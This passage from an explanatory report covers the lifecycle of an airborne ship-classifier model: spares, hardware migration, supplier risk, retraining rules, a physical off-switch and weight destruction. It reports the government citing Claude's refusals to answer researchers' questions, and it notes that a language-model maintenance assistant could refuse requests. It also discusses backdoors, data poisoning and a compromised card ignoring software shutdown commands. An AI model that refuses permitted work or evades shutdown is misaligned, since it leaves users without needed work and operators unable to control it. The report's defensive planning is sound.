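Buying spare parts early solves part of the problem. If one card in 20 fails each year, the fleet will lose about 14 in seven years, and 20 spares give a 95 percent chance of having enough. Covering all 25 years would take 62 spares. Spares would protect the fleet from failed hardware and from brokers who sell counterfeits, but not from flaws in a driver that nobody fixes. The air force should also store the conversion program, the driver installers and a laptop that can run them, because a card is of little use without a working computer to load its software.

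Some owners will question replacing a card that still works. Flying it for a few years after support ends is a reasonable risk if the card stays behind one-way links and the gateway, and technicians use a dedicated laptop. The case for keeping it weakens with each new connection and each unrepaired flaw in the maintenance software.

### Moving the model to a new card

When engineers replace a card, they have to repeat most of the earlier checks. The replacement may have new network ports, draw more power and come from a different supplier. Its chip may check different signatures, so engineers have to install the public keys again. They also have to repeat the regression test on the rig and ask for a new authorisation. The gateway limits this work, because the mission computer still receives the same 16-bit labels whatever card produces them.

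Analysts should compare the converted model on the new card with the original on the old card. Suppose the two disagree on 40 of 10,000 test images, and the original is correct on 15 and the converted model on 25. If 12 of the 15 new errors are missile boats, the converted model is worse at its most important task, even though its overall accuracy is a tenth of a percentage point higher. Analysts should inspect every disagreement themselves, which takes less than an hour for 40 images. They should also search the converted file for backdoors again, since the new card may round the weights differently.

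### Depending on a supplier

A government order can also end the use of a supplier's product. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products, including its Claude language models, from the Pentagon's supply chain. Hegseth acted under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

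The Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products and set a 30 September deadline for ending all related work. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that a contractor has to remove the products only if a contracting officer specifically instructs it to in writing.

The government argued that a model with built-in restrictions might refuse to work during an operation and cost lives. According to Steptoe, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic replied that the law required malicious intent, which Hegseth had not found, that an immediate ban was not the only reasonable option, and that the Pentagon was punishing it for its public statements. The refusals cited in court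 had since been resolved, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, whose *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is critical of the ruling.

Two courts reached different results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one of the laws, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That law concerns risks from an "adversary". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. That law covers "any person", and the majority held that it does not require malice, though the dissenting judge disagreed. The majority also found that failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had prompted the ban.

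The second designation remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. As of early December 2026, no decision appears to be public.

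The case involves two separate engineering risks. The first is that a supplier could change a model after delivery. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could do this to the deployed government version of Claude, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though the court still considered possible future updates. On the patrol aircraft, the air gap and a second signature from the air force would prevent unapproved changes. The second risk is that the model has learned to refuse certain requests, which isolation cannot fix. A mechanic's language-model assistant could refuse a request, but a ship classifier could not, because it only calculates scores. Testers can try the requests that mechanics are likely to make, but they cannot try every possible request.

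A ban can also make an air force lose a working product because of a dispute between its own government and the supplier. NSPM-11's contract terms against suppliers disabling a system would not prevent that. A ban could also affect tools that are not installed on the aircraft. If the contractor had used a banned model to write the gateway's program, it might have to report this use, so its records should include AI coding tools.

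Foreign buyers have even less control. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year, roughly $300 million deal for Maven, software from the American company Palantir that helps commanders analyse a battlefield. Poland's defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* points out that this does not settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave.

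The air force that owns the patrol aircraft could depend less on the original contractor by buying the right to use the weights indefinitely, along with copies of the training images, the training program and the conversion tools. Every few years, it could pay another company to rebuild the classifier from those files. If that company failed, the air force would learn what was missing while the original contractor could still supply it.

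### Rules for retraining

Retraining can repair drift, but it also gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. Five rules would limit the damage:

1. Retrain only for a stated reason, such as a new class of ship, a confirmed disguise or a fall in accuracy that analysts have traced to changed conditions.
2. Have people label the new images. If the contractor uses the old model's labels, about one in 20 will be wrong, and the new model will learn the old one's mistakes.
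3. Set aside images from any suspected attack until someone has examined them, in case an enemy staged them.
4. Compare the old and new releases for each class of ship. If warships are 1 percent of the images, a fall in their accuracy from 95 to 80 percent lowers the overall figure by only 0.15 percentage points.
5. Never let the weights change in flight. Otherwise the fleet would soon carry 40 different models, none of which anyone had tested.

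### Switching the classifier off

The crew should be able to cut the card's power with a physical switch, because a compromised card could ignore a software command. The display should then immediately remove all labels and show that the classifier is off. A label left from a minute earlier could be attached to the wrong ship.

The squadron also needs written conditions for switching off the whole fleet's classifiers, since a commander will be reluctant to give up a useful tool during an operation. One condition could be an unexplained hash on any aircraft, because the same laptop may have loaded others. Another could be confirmation that ships that threaten the aircraft are using a disguise. A worn camera would justify switching off only that aircraft's card. Before switching a card back on, technicians should find the cause, reload an approved release and test it on images with known answers.

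Crews can go back to working without the classifier only if they still have the people and skills to do so. Suppose each aircraft once carried two people to watch for ships, and the air force removed one because the classifier was doing well. Switching the classifier off would then leave the crew less able to spot ships than before the upgrade. The air force should keep enough trained observers and have crews fly perhaps one patrol in four without the classifier's labels. Those patrols would also show how much the classifier helps.

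### Destroying weights and data

Retired equipment can still reveal what the model recognises and which disguises might fool it. With 60 cards in each of four generations, the air force would have to account for 240 cards by serial number. Copies of the weights would also be on release discs, transfer stations, the contractor's computers and backups. When a card fails in service, technicians should remove its storage before returning it to the maker for repair.

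Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in an index. Overwriting it is also unreliable, because flash memory moves data between cells to spread wear and may leave an old copy behind. A better method is to encrypt the weights from the start, keep the key in a separate chip on the card, and erase the key at retirement. The encrypted file is then useless unless someone has copied the key or later breaks the encryption. Also shredding the storage chips guards against both.

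Some material is worth keeping, because investigators may need an old release to explain an accident and the next patrol aircraft's designers will want the labelled images. The air force could keep one encrypted copy of each release with its test records and set a date for destroying it. It should also cancel the signing keys and the contractor's access. If it sells the aircraft to another country, it should remove the cards first, because the buyer may later resell them or lose one to an enemy.
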